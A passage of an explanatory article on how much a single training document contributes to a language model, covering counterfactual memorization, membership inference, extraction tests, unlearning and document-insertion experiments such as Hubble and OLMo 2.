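# What a single training document contributes to a language model: memorized examples and widely supported knowledge

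## What it means for a model to depend on a document

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Developers build one by training it on a vast collection of web pages, books, news articles, computer code and other texts, each of which is called a training document. Some of what a model can write depends on a single training document, but much more depends on thousands of overlapping documents, none of which matters much alone. Removing one document from the collection before training would therefore affect the first kind of text much more than the second.

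A woman finds an old club newsletter online that lists her phone number, and she asks an AI company to delete the page from its training data so that its chatbot can't give the number out. Deleting that page might well be enough. A developer at the same company wants a model that knows nothing useful about a dangerous subject, such as the production of nerve agents. This request doesn't come with a list of pages to delete, and deleting any one chemistry page will do almost nothing to fulfill it.

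### How training spreads a document through a model

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks turned into numbers. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes sentences by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights, and modern models have billions of them.

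The parameters start out random. In training, the software takes a batch of documents, predicts the next token at each position, and compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. It then shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely, and repeats the process with the next batch. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) works through a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" a little more probable after "There are few". Training on a sentence from a Lemony Snicket novel, "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", makes "sights" more probable instead. Both sentences change the same parameters, and neither has parameters of its own. After millions more updates, the parameters hold a kind of compromise among all the texts.

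So nobody can open the model and find the newsletter. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model, which has no records to delete, with a database, where an engineer can delete one record and leave the rest alone.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with one billion parameters could then hold about 450 megabytes. A common rule of thumb pairs a model of that size with 20 billion tokens of training text, or very roughly 80 gigabytes, so the model can't store most of that text word for word. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize particular texts until their capacity fills up, then memorize less and rely more on general patterns.

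Some passages survive word for word, but even these aren't stored separately from everything else the model has learned. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 short, simple stories, plus another 100 that they repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons (small computing units inside the model) responsible for the repeated material. One of their two methods removed the random strings quite cleanly. Neither worked well on ordinary stories, where the model tended either to retain the memorized text or to get worse at predicting other stories too. Their explanation is that the model uses the same mechanisms for a memorized piece of normal English as for normal English in general. The setup was small and artificial, so the size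 of the effect may not be the same in commercial models. The newsletter would be hard to classify in any case, because its sentences resemble the stories and its phone number resembles the random strings.

### Two questions and their four combinations

People arguing about what a model "contains" often confuse the question of whether the model can reproduce some content with the question of whether it would still do so if a particular document had been absent from its training data.

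Anyone with access to a model can prompt it to see what it can produce about a document's content. Testing directly whether that output depends on the document requires a second model, retrained from the start without the document, and this model usually doesn't exist. Both models can learn about the content from the other documents, so that contribution cancels in the comparison and leaves the effect of the document itself, as *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, explains. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses this comparison to measure how much better models predict a document when it was in their training data than when it was not. A single pair of models gives a poor measurement because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data can produce models with different outputs.

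The answers combine in four ways:

| Can the model reproduce the content? | Would it do so without the document? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A phone number that appears only in one club newsletter |
| Yes | Yes | The fact that Paris is a city in France |
| No | No | The part numbers in a badly scanned spare-parts list |
| No | Yes | One person's email address, which comes out only after the company deletes another person's page |

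The phone number is example-specific content, meaning the model has it only because one or very few training documents contained it. In this case, deleting those documents and retraining the model should work about as well as the woman hopes.

The fact that Paris is the capital of France is broadly supported: so many documents state or imply it that removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Support can also come from sources that nobody thought to check. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, even though the collection had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. The collection did include people's personal photographs of him, from places like Disney World.

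The parts list stands for content that appeared in training but was not learned. Zhang and colleagues found that even models trained on such texts predicted them poorly. These texts were often badly formatted or in foreign languages, but models also commonly fail to learn well-formatted content. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into a set of Wikipedia passages, each address exactly once. They trained GPT-2 XL further on these passages and then gave it 25,000 prompts. Many of the addresses did not appear in its output. However, some addresses that did not appear at one stage of training appeared at a later one, after the model had trained on other addresses that looked similar, so an address's absence at one stage does not guarantee that it will stay hidden.

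Borkar and colleagues produced the case in the last row of the table in the same experiments. They deleted every address they had extracted from the model, retrained it without them, and ran the same prompts again. New addresses appeared, and it took four rounds before the prompts turned up nothing more. Chance differences between training runs don't explain this, since models retrained with nothing deleted revealed fewer new addresses. The newly exposed addresses had been near the threshold in the original model, which already gave them a fairly high probability. The deleted addresses did go away, but a company that grants one person's deletion request can expose someone else's address.

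### Reproduction, facts and traces

The standard test for the first question is extraction, getting a model to output a passage of its training text, usually by giving it the opening words. A typical version gives the model the first 50 tokens of a document and checks whether it continues with the next 50.

Extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a document's exact wording. That suits a phone number, where the exact digits are the information, but not most other content. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorization from factual memorization, where the model gives the same information in entirely different words, and notes that models very often learn facts without memorizing any document that states them. A model's failure to recite a page of a chemistry textbook tells the developer very little about how much chemistry it can explain.

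A document can also leave a trace in a model that never shows up as output. Membership inference looks for such traces by using the model's behavior to test whether a given text was in its training data. The usual clue is that the model predicts the text unusually well. Researchers score these tests by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) explains the AUC as the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

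A test for whether a text was in a model's training data can easily get a good AUC by detecting some other difference between the texts inside the training data and those outside it. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the inside texts and articles from 2023 onwards as the outside texts. A program that only counted words, with no access to any language model, caught 94.7% of the inside articles at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because Wikipedia had changed over the years. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using models whose training order is public. It stopped at a fixed point in the shuffled order and compared texts from before that point with texts from after it, so that the two groups had no systematic difference. Six published tests, on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, then had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513,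 about the same as guessing.

Methods that use more compute do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to compare how models behave when trained with and without a given text. Under ordinary training conditions, their best AUC was 0.699. Of the 1,000 texts their method flagged most strongly for one model, 713 had been in its training data. Extracting any of these 713 was impractical, since even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

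The woman with the newsletter has no easy way to prove from the chatbot's behavior that the page was in the training data. Even if she could prove it, that wouldn't show that the chatbot can give out her number.

### Copies, paraphrases and mentions

Whether a model would lose something without a given document depends on what else is in the training data. An exact duplicate is the same text again, as when two websites host the same newsletter. A near-duplicate is the same text with small changes, such as a wire story that two newspapers run under different headlines. A paraphrase gives the same content in other words. Developers routinely remove duplicates before training, but the usual software compares wording, so paraphrases tend to remain. Partial overlap can matter too. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes evidence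 that a model can piece together a memorized passage from several texts that each match only part of it.

For a single fact, the mention count is a better guide than the number of copies. The mention count is the number of training documents in which the parts of the fact, such as a person and a birthplace, appear together. A model depends entirely on one document for a fact with a count of one, but no single document matters when the count is 5,000. The count is crude, since a page can name a person and a city without stating that the person was born there, but a computer can calculate it for millions of facts.

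### Unlearning and the retrained model

Retraining a large model after every request would be very expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change an already trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge, which they call unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, distinguishes those that try to remove the information from those that only try to suppress it, leaving it in the model and blocking the output. A suppression filter that stops a chatbot from printing the woman's phone number may need to keep a copy of the number to recognize it.

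Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" for unlearning, a term Bogen and colleagues rightly keep in quotation marks. A model retrained without the deleted page has certainly not learned from it, but could still generate her phone number. It has trained on many other phone numbers and could produce hers without having seen it.

This affects how an unlearning method should be graded. If the task is to undo the effect of one document, the unlearned model should behave like a model retrained without it, including any correct answers that model still gives. If unlearning one travel blog leaves a model unable to place Paris in France, the method has removed too much. The developer worried about nerve agents needs a different target. If a model retrained without the 50 deleted pages can still explain the synthesis, an unlearning method that reproduces its behavior has not solved the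 developer's problem.

### Why some requests name documents and others name topics

Deletion requests usually name documents, works or people because the complaint concerns where the content came from or whom it describes. Privacy laws, including the European right to erasure, give people claims over data about themselves. Copyright protects a particular work but not the facts in it. Bogen and colleagues observe that if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about the person from other sources. The scope of a request can be unclear, such as whether a request to delete someone's photographs covers a family picture with that person in the background, but there is still something definite to search for.

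A safety goal covers a topic because the harm comes from what a user could do with an answer, whichever document it came from. Often no single document is the source of the harmful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Each lesson is harmless and has many near-duplicates and paraphrases, and removing them all would leave a model that can't do chemistry. Even after a successful removal, a user can paste the missing material into the prompt, and a model that still knows enough general chemistry can reason about it.

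## News articles left in and out of 400 small models

Retraining a model without each document in turn is impractical for a large collection. Two million articles would require two million retrained models, and many times more to average out chance. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with and without each document using 400 models per collection, leaving a random three quarters of the documents out of each model's training data.

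### The formula, with a small example

Their definition of counterfactual memorization is a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin S}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here x is a document, S is a random subset of the collection, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well that model predicts x, and E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy for M. They gave the model the true text up to each point, checked whether its top guess for the next token was right, and averaged the results over the document. A score of 0.3 means that models trained on the document get, on average, 30 more of every 100 tokens right than models trained without it.

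To estimate the score, they trained all the models first. Then, for each document, they sorted the models into those that had trained on it and those that hadn't. The same models serve for every document, and only the sorting changes. Suppose there are eight models, each trained on a random quarter of a collection, and take two documents with invented numbers:

| Document | Accuracy of the models trained with it | Accuracy of the models trained without it | Score |
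|---|---|---|---|
| Club newsletter | 0.80, 0.76 (mean 0.78) | 0.40, 0.44, 0.38, 0.42, 0.41, 0.41 (mean 0.41) | 0.37 |
| Page about one zip code | 0.95, 0.93 (mean 0.94) | 0.92, 0.93, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.88 (mean 0.91) | 0.03 |

Models trained on the zip code page predict it almost perfectly, but models trained without it do nearly as well, because they have trained on the same template filled in for other zip codes. Someone who looked at only one model trained on the page would probably conclude that it had memorized the page.

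With 400 models instead of eight, the subtraction for each document compares about 100 models trained with it and 300 trained without it. To check that this was enough, Zhang and colleagues split the models into separate groups and ranked the documents with each group. The rankings agreed closely with one another even when each group had only 96 models.

### Why memorizing a rare example can pay off

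The formula comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which applied it to classifiers, programs that attach labels to things, such as "bird" to a photograph. Classifiers often reproduce 95 to 100% of their training labels, including mistaken ones, but score only 50 to 80% on new examples. Feldman argued that fitting the training labels this closely is the best available strategy for a lot of real data, although the textbook view treats it as a fault that good training should prevent.

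A category like "bird" contains many smaller groups that differ in species, angle and lighting. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a training set of photographs, many of the rare groups will appear exactly once.

Suppose a training set of n photographs has only one of a puffin from behind, and the others don't help the classifier identify it. If such pictures make up roughly one in n of all pictures, there's a decent chance that another will come along later, and a classifier that memorized the label will get it right. If no similar picture will ever appear again, memorizing the label doesn't help, but it does very little harm. One example isn't enough to tell these situations apart, so a classifier can only learn the useful rare cases by memorizing the useless ones too.

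Feldman turned this into an inequality. In its simplest form, a classifier's error is at least

$$\text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{number of once-only training examples it gets wrong})$$

where τ₁ is the expected frequency, among all future examples, of an item that appeared exactly once in training. His numerical example has 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training samples, with the second most common item half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so each once-only example that the classifier fails to fit costs it about half of one n-th in accuracy. About 17% of the samples appear only once. With ten possible labels, a classifier that doesn't fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible error of roughly 15%.

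Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who led the language model study, later tested this on image collections. Classifiers trained without the memorized examples were significantly less accurate. They also found many pairs of odd-looking pictures, one from the training data and one from the test data, in which a classifier's success on the test picture depended on training on the other.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it's unclear how far the theory's formal results apply to more typical datasets. The core result also concerns labels, whereas a language model can memorize entire passages. The theory still explains why developers can't expect better training methods to eliminate memorization without a tradeoff. If only one document describes an obscure event, a model has to retain something from that document to answer questions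 about the event.

### What scored high and what scored low

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles). For each collection, they took the first 2.1 million or so documents and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of those documents.

Each model trained on its share of the data 60 times, whereas developers of large models typically use most of their text only once. After about five passes, the models were already getting worse at predicting new text. By the end, the RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training articles and 31.1% in articles they had not trained on. Feldman showed for classifiers that the average memorization score should be about equal to this kind of gap, so a typical news article here scores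 around 0.16. That figure mostly reflects the 60 passes, so it is not a reliable estimate for a commercial chatbot. The ranking of documents is more informative than the size of their scores.

Text with odd formatting scored highest. An American Jewish Congress announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork and wonton soup scored 0.58, as did a page that mixed English and Arabic. News reports of specific events came next. One, about a Texas school that withdrew an honors student's suspension, scored 0.28. Pages built from templates scored near the bottom. Two notices from a stock options website, which differed in little besides the company, dates and prices, both scored 0.036.

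Whole websites followed the same pattern. The United Nations Digital Library, which has documents in many languages, and a site of television listings both scored high. Hot Air, a commentary site, scored lower, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because it quotes other outlets at length.

About 38,000 of the RealNews articles had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation -0.39). The subtraction should produce this pattern, because models trained without a much-copied article have usually trained on some of its near-duplicates. Extraction, by contrast, gets easier as the number of copies grows.

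Training on random quarters of the collection probably weakens this correlation. If an article has exactly one near-duplicate, about three quarters of the models trained without the article also lack the near-duplicate. The article then looks harder to replace than it would in the full collection, which always contains the second copy.

### What one article does for another

The same 400 models can also show whether training on one article helps with a different one. Counterfactual influence is the same subtraction, with accuracy measured on another text x′:

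$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,[M(A(S), x')] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin S}\,[M(A(S), x')]$$

An article's memorization score is just its influence on itself. Zhang and colleagues calculated the influence of training articles on a separate set of articles that none of the models had trained on. For most of those articles, no single training article made any noticeable difference. The exceptions usually had a close relative in the training data:

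| Training article | Other article | Memorization score | Influence on the other article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeologists at work in an Israeli cave | The same text at a second web address | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| A book by the retired Pope Benedict XVI | Almost the same report on another site | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| An Anaheim Ducks preseason hockey game | A slightly reworded report of the game | 0.144 | 0.067 |
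| A recall of Butterball turkey | A report of the recall with much less detail | 0.209 | 0.036 |

Training on the cave article improved accuracy on its exact duplicate as much as on the article itself, as it should if the measurement works. The turkey article listed package sizes, lot codes and barcode numbers that the other report didn't. Training on it improved accuracy on its own text by 21 points but on the other report by less than 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute influence at this level largely to stock phrases, such as the names of the government agencies involved. A model trained without the turkey article would probably be worse mainly at predicting the lot codes.

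Among articles with memorization scores above 0.4, the largest influence an article had on any other dropped off sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these articles are low-quality text, which a model can only learn by rote and doesn't help it predict anything else.

One article written by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on RealNews, gave the exchange rates of the Azerbaijani currency for April 15. A real article with the rates for March 15 had an influence of 0.18 on it. The calculation used the 400 small models, not Grover, so it shows that the March article would help a small model predict Grover's text. It suggests, but does not show, that Grover needed the March article.

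The pairs with the strongest influence all shared a lot of wording. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would also show strong influence between paraphrases, but their experiment couldn't test this.

### Near-duplicates lower the score and raise the risk

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found that a document with a low score can still be at serious privacy risk.

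The researchers further trained GPT-Neo, a public model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions and answers from a collection called Natural Questions. Their data contained 1,000 ordinary records, each a question with its answer. It also contained 100 other records, each in its original form and as four near-duplicates that each had one random token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of these 1,500 records, and calculated the influence of every record on every other.

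Meeus and colleagues measured influence by the drop in loss (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model), so their numbers aren't comparable with Zhang's accuracy scores. A record's influence on itself averaged 1.410 for the unique records and 0.495 for the records with near-duplicates. By this measure, the records with near-duplicates seem less worrying than the unique ones.

Then they gave a model the questions and compared its answers with the originals using BLEU, which scores overlap in word sequences from 0 to 1. The answers averaged 0.070 for unique records and 0.363 for records with near-duplicates, about five times as high.

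One of the repeated records is about the origin of the name "Chilean sea bass". The model reproduced most of the answer, including a whole sentence about appealing to the American market and the two names the inventor had considered and rejected. But it credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s instead of Lee Lantz in 1977, as in the record. A copyright holder would still see this as copying, even though the model got the inventor wrong. The model's answer to a unique record, about the quarterback Brett Favre's retirement, was largely made up. Its BLEU score was 0.086, barely above the 0.062 for a question that wasn't in the training data.

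The repeated records have low self-influence because the models trained without one version had almost always trained on nearly the same text. Each version had a 50% chance of being in any given model's data, so a model without the original had a 94% chance of having at least one of the four near-duplicates. The score of 0.495 is a fair estimate of what this one version adds to the others, which is what matters for a request to delete only that version, but it doesn't show whether the model can recite the text.

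Meeus and colleagues found a better warning sign by dividing the largest influence on each record by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records, meaning that nothing else in the data came close to the main source. It averaged 1.3 for records with near-duplicates, because another version had nearly as much influence. A company can infer from a ratio close to 1 that deleting one record will leave a substitute behind, but not how many substitutes there are.

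They had planted those near-duplicates themselves, so they also tried the ratio on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using 1,000 image classifiers. Among pictures with above-average self-influence, they inspected the six with the lowest ratios and found that each had a visible near-duplicate in the collection. For the picture with the lowest ratio, its influence on itself was 0.6680, and its near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681.

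### One document in a larger model

Training 400 copies of a commercial model to process a deletion request would be impractical. In the largest experiment of this type, Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models to run membership tests on each model, at sizes up to one billion parameters. The reference models trained on random halves of a collection, so the design is close to Zhang's, but most of their models went through the data only once. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC of the test rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. Their one-billion-parameter model, trained for a single pass on an amount of text suited to its size, gave an AUC of 0.553. Zhang's 60 passes must have made single documents far easier to detect than they would be in normal training.

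Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. The best known are influence functions, which use the finished model to estimate how its parameters would shift if training had given one document slightly less weight. They compare the direction in which the document pushes the parameters with the direction that would change a given output, and correct for the curvature of the loss. Newer versions need less computation. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) needs only two runs of the model per query, with the parameters nudged in opposite directions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) optimizes two copies of a model in opposite ways and ranks training documents by how much the loss on each one changes.

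Influence functions estimate the result of a retraining experiment that almost nobody runs. The theory behind them assumes that training has fully settled and that the loss has a simple bowl shape, and neither is typically true of language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and see whether the estimates predict their outputs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data. A company could use such a method to find pages worth checking, but a low score doesn't justify telling the woman with the newsletter that her page had no effect.

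In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used a method from economics to estimate memorization without retraining models. They applied it to copies of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. Suppose a model's score on a batch of texts improves by 5 points over the period when it trains on them, while its score on texts outside the training data improves by 3 points. The extra 2 points are the estimated effect of training on the batch. They found that larger models memorize more and retain it longer, and that the pattern in a model with 410 million parameters predicts the pattern in the largest one quite well. Much of the effect faded by the end of the first pass through the data, and what remained was strongest for the batches seen last. These estimates are averages over large groups of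 texts, so the method can't measure the effect of one newsletter.

Two studies from 2026 returned to direct measurement. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 models of 124 million parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they inserted a 194-token passage into the training data once, at step 200 of 9,536. One version of the passage was about a real person whose name appears four times in the training data, and another was about an invented person. Fifty steps later, the models had clearly learned both versions. They predicted the passage better than models that had received a different one, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one (a nat is a unit of log-probability). By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. A small effect could have remained, since for the invented person their test could reliably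 detect only differences of 0.025 nats or more.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this with a real model, OLMo 2 1B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and its order, so they could rerun a late training stage of 50 billion tokens with some of the text replaced. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. For comparison, they used the institute's original model, which was trained without any of these documents.

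The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. Training on a document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But it varied so much between documents that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, even with the original run for comparison. Groups are much easier to detect. A test of 13 matched pairs together had an 80% chance of detecting the training, so a publisher with a large archive is far better placed to show that its work was used than the woman with one newsletter.

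Banaei and colleagues also inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times. Each extra copy added about as much as the first, so the effect grew from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. This seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that repeated articles have low scores. The likely explanation is that Zhang's models had trained on every article 60 times and had little left to learn from another copy, while OLMo 2 was far from that point. Even so, removing one of 32 copies would undo only about 3% of the total effect.

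As in the Pythia models, the effect faded with further training. Documents inserted near the start of the stage retained at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, compared with up to 82% for those inserted near the end. But the early documents had a much higher peak, because training changes the parameters more early in the stage, so the final effects were nearly equal. After the institute's full process for turning the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

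Scientific papers from arXiv, a public archive, made up about 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted. The model also got better at predicting arXiv papers that were never inserted, by 0.0421 nats per token. That is nearly twice the additional improvement from inserting a paper itself. So only about a third of the total improvement on a typical inserted paper came from its own presence in the training data, and most of the rest probably came from the thousands of other papers inserted alongside it.

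## Passages inserted once to 256 times in the Hubble models

By 2022, three research groups had shown that a model is more likely to recite a passage when its training collection contains more copies of it. Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages before training and cut word-for-word copying about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues found that models regenerate heavily repeated passages far more often than rare ones. Carlini and colleagues found that extraction rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds about as much as the one before. They also extracted more text from larger models and with longer prompts.

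Most of this evidence came from passages with many copies on the web. Those tend to be software licenses, legal notices and pages built from templates, which are easy to predict even if the model hasn't memorized them. A model that completes a license correctly may have memorized it, or may be predicting the text from what it learned from other licenses.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued with the right 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54% of the passages in its training data, but also for about 1.84% of passages from entries written after its training ended. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. When they required 50 correct tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the 5,000 training passages and only one of the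 5,000 later ones, which turned out to contain text from the training data. Long matches are much better evidence of memorization, but finding out how many copies it takes to produce them requires an experiment that controls the number of copies.

### Random copy counts

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) chose at random how many times to insert each passage. They started with about 500 billion tokens of web text from which exact duplicates had already been removed. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on either all of this text or 100 billion tokens of it. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they trained a standard model on the web text alone and a second model on the same text with extra documents inserted, for a total of eight models.

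The inserted documents included 1,000-character excerpts from popular and little-known books, recent Wikipedia passages, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each document 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (the smaller sets used only 0, 1, 16 and 256). To keep those counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training collection and 0.016% of the larger one.

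Because the draw was random, the book excerpts with 64 copies should be inherently no easier to predict, on average, than those with none. Any large difference in the model's predictions must therefore come from the copies. This design measures the average effect of repetition with a single model, whereas the news article experiment needed 400 models. But each excerpt has only one copy count, so the design can't measure how much more copies would have improved the model's prediction of a particular excerpt.

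### What one copy leaves behind

The simplest membership test, the loss attack, ranks texts by how well the model predicts them. Wei and colleagues used it to tell inserted documents from similar ones with zero copies. These are the AUC scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Copies | Little-known books, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model | Exam questions, 8B model | Little-known books, 1B model |
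|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.504 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.552 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.730 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The test almost always detects that the larger model trained on an excerpt inserted 64 times, but it does barely better than chance on excerpts inserted once, and part of that small advantage is luck. The standard 8B model never trained on any of these excerpts, yet the same test gives 0.522 for the one-copy books because the draw happened to pick slightly easier ones. A single copy therefore raised the score by only about 0.017. For biographies, it raised the score by 0.049, from 0.489 to 0.538.

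On the book excerpts, the 1B model needed 64 copies to reach the score that the 8B model reached with 16. The biographies and exam questions show a similar gap.

A model needs more copies of a passage to recite it than to predict it better. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made it significantly easier to predict, but Wei and colleagues saw no significant increase in word-for-word reproduction until 16 copies.

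On three of the test sets, though, models trained on 100 billion tokens answered more questions correctly after even a single exposure to the question and its answer. A likely reason is that a small change in probability can decide between two answers to which the model already assigns about equal probability. The same change would help very little with a phone number, because the model has to get every digit right.

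Wei and colleagues had also expected the models to memorize excerpts from popular books more easily, because other web pages discuss those books. The 1B model showed no noticeable difference and the 8B model only a slight one. Discussion of a book apparently does little to help a model memorize a particular 1,000-character passage from it.

### Sixty passes over the news articles

The 400 small news models trained on each of their articles 60 times, which inflated the memorization scores. This makes each article's exposure count close to that of the table's 64-copy row, where documents are easy to detect.

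The match is loose. The news models were far smaller than either Hubble model, and smaller models need more copies. But each news article made up a much larger share of its model's training data, about one part in 525,000, compared with very roughly one part in 30 million for a book excerpt with 64 copies in Hubble's larger collection. These differences have opposite effects, so nobody can convert a score from one experiment into a score for the other.

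The comparison still suggests that an article could score high in the news experiment and leave little in a large model that trained on it once. The Texas school story that scored 0.28 might be an example. Deleting a page like the club newsletter, which has one copy in a huge collection, may change the model very little. This fits the tiny average effect that Banaei and colleagues measured for single insertions in OLMo 2, and the passages that Speck and Shepard could no longer detect by the end of training.

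### Do models recite text that occurs only once?

An average can hide exceptions, and privacy complaints are usually about exceptions. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for them in models whose entire training data is public and searchable. They ran the usual 50-token extraction test ten times on each of 1,000 random training documents.

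Comma is a model with seven billion parameters trained on openly licensed text. Of the 1,000 opening passages, 938 occurred only once in its training data. The model reproduced the true continuation in 0.9% of its outputs for these passages and in 48.5% for the 26 passages that occurred ten or more times. OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, reproduced 0.2% of the continuations for passages that occurred once and 2.8% for those that occurred at least ten times, though only 86 of its passages were unique.

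So a model can reproduce text that occurs only once in its training data, but this is rare. Even the 0.9% probably overstates the effect of a single exposure, because Comma typically trained on such text more than once. It trained for two trillion tokens on a dataset of about 464 billion, so it must have gone through its text more than four times on average.

Barmina and colleagues also searched more broadly for outputs that copied at least 50 tokens from anywhere in the training data. When Comma continued training documents, 5.1% of its outputs contained a copied span whose opening occurred exactly once in that data. The figure for OLMo 3 was 0.4%. When they prompted Comma with everyday sentences that aren't in its training data, Comma's figure fell to 0.3%.

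The 5.1% is less alarming than it looks next to the 0.9%, because the search counts only exact matches. If a website's license differs from a thousand others by a company name, a span that includes the name counts as occurring once, even though the model has trained on a thousand near-duplicates. Much of the long copied text in these experiments was licenses, code and other boilerplate. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying models during training, cites research that attributes many apparent cases of memorization from one exposure to the model rebuilding templated text or common patterns. Barmina and colleagues did not run a comparison with similar text from outside the training data, which would have shown how much of the copying was rebuilding.

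*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes models of about three billion parameters trained on book excerpts repeated a fixed number of times. These models also memorized an excerpt only after a fair amount of repetition.

It is less clear why models memorize a few rare passages anyway. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorized passages through the training of the Pythia models. For passages with many copies, they found that training on other text repeatedly moved the parameters in the wrong direction, so the model partly forgot the passage between copies. This would explain why those passages needed so many copies. The effect was weaker for the rare passages that the models memorized, but the comparison left out any rare passages that other text had erased.

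A company asked to delete a page that appears once in its training data can't tell from these averages whether the page is one of the exceptions. It can prompt the model with the start of the page, but Cooper and colleagues point out that a failed extraction doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the text.

### Birthdays, email addresses and other personal details

The invented biographies in Hubble are closer to the kind of text a privacy request concerns. Each is a short text in a fixed template that gives a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long random ID. Wei and colleagues tested what someone could extract from the model depending on how much they already knew.

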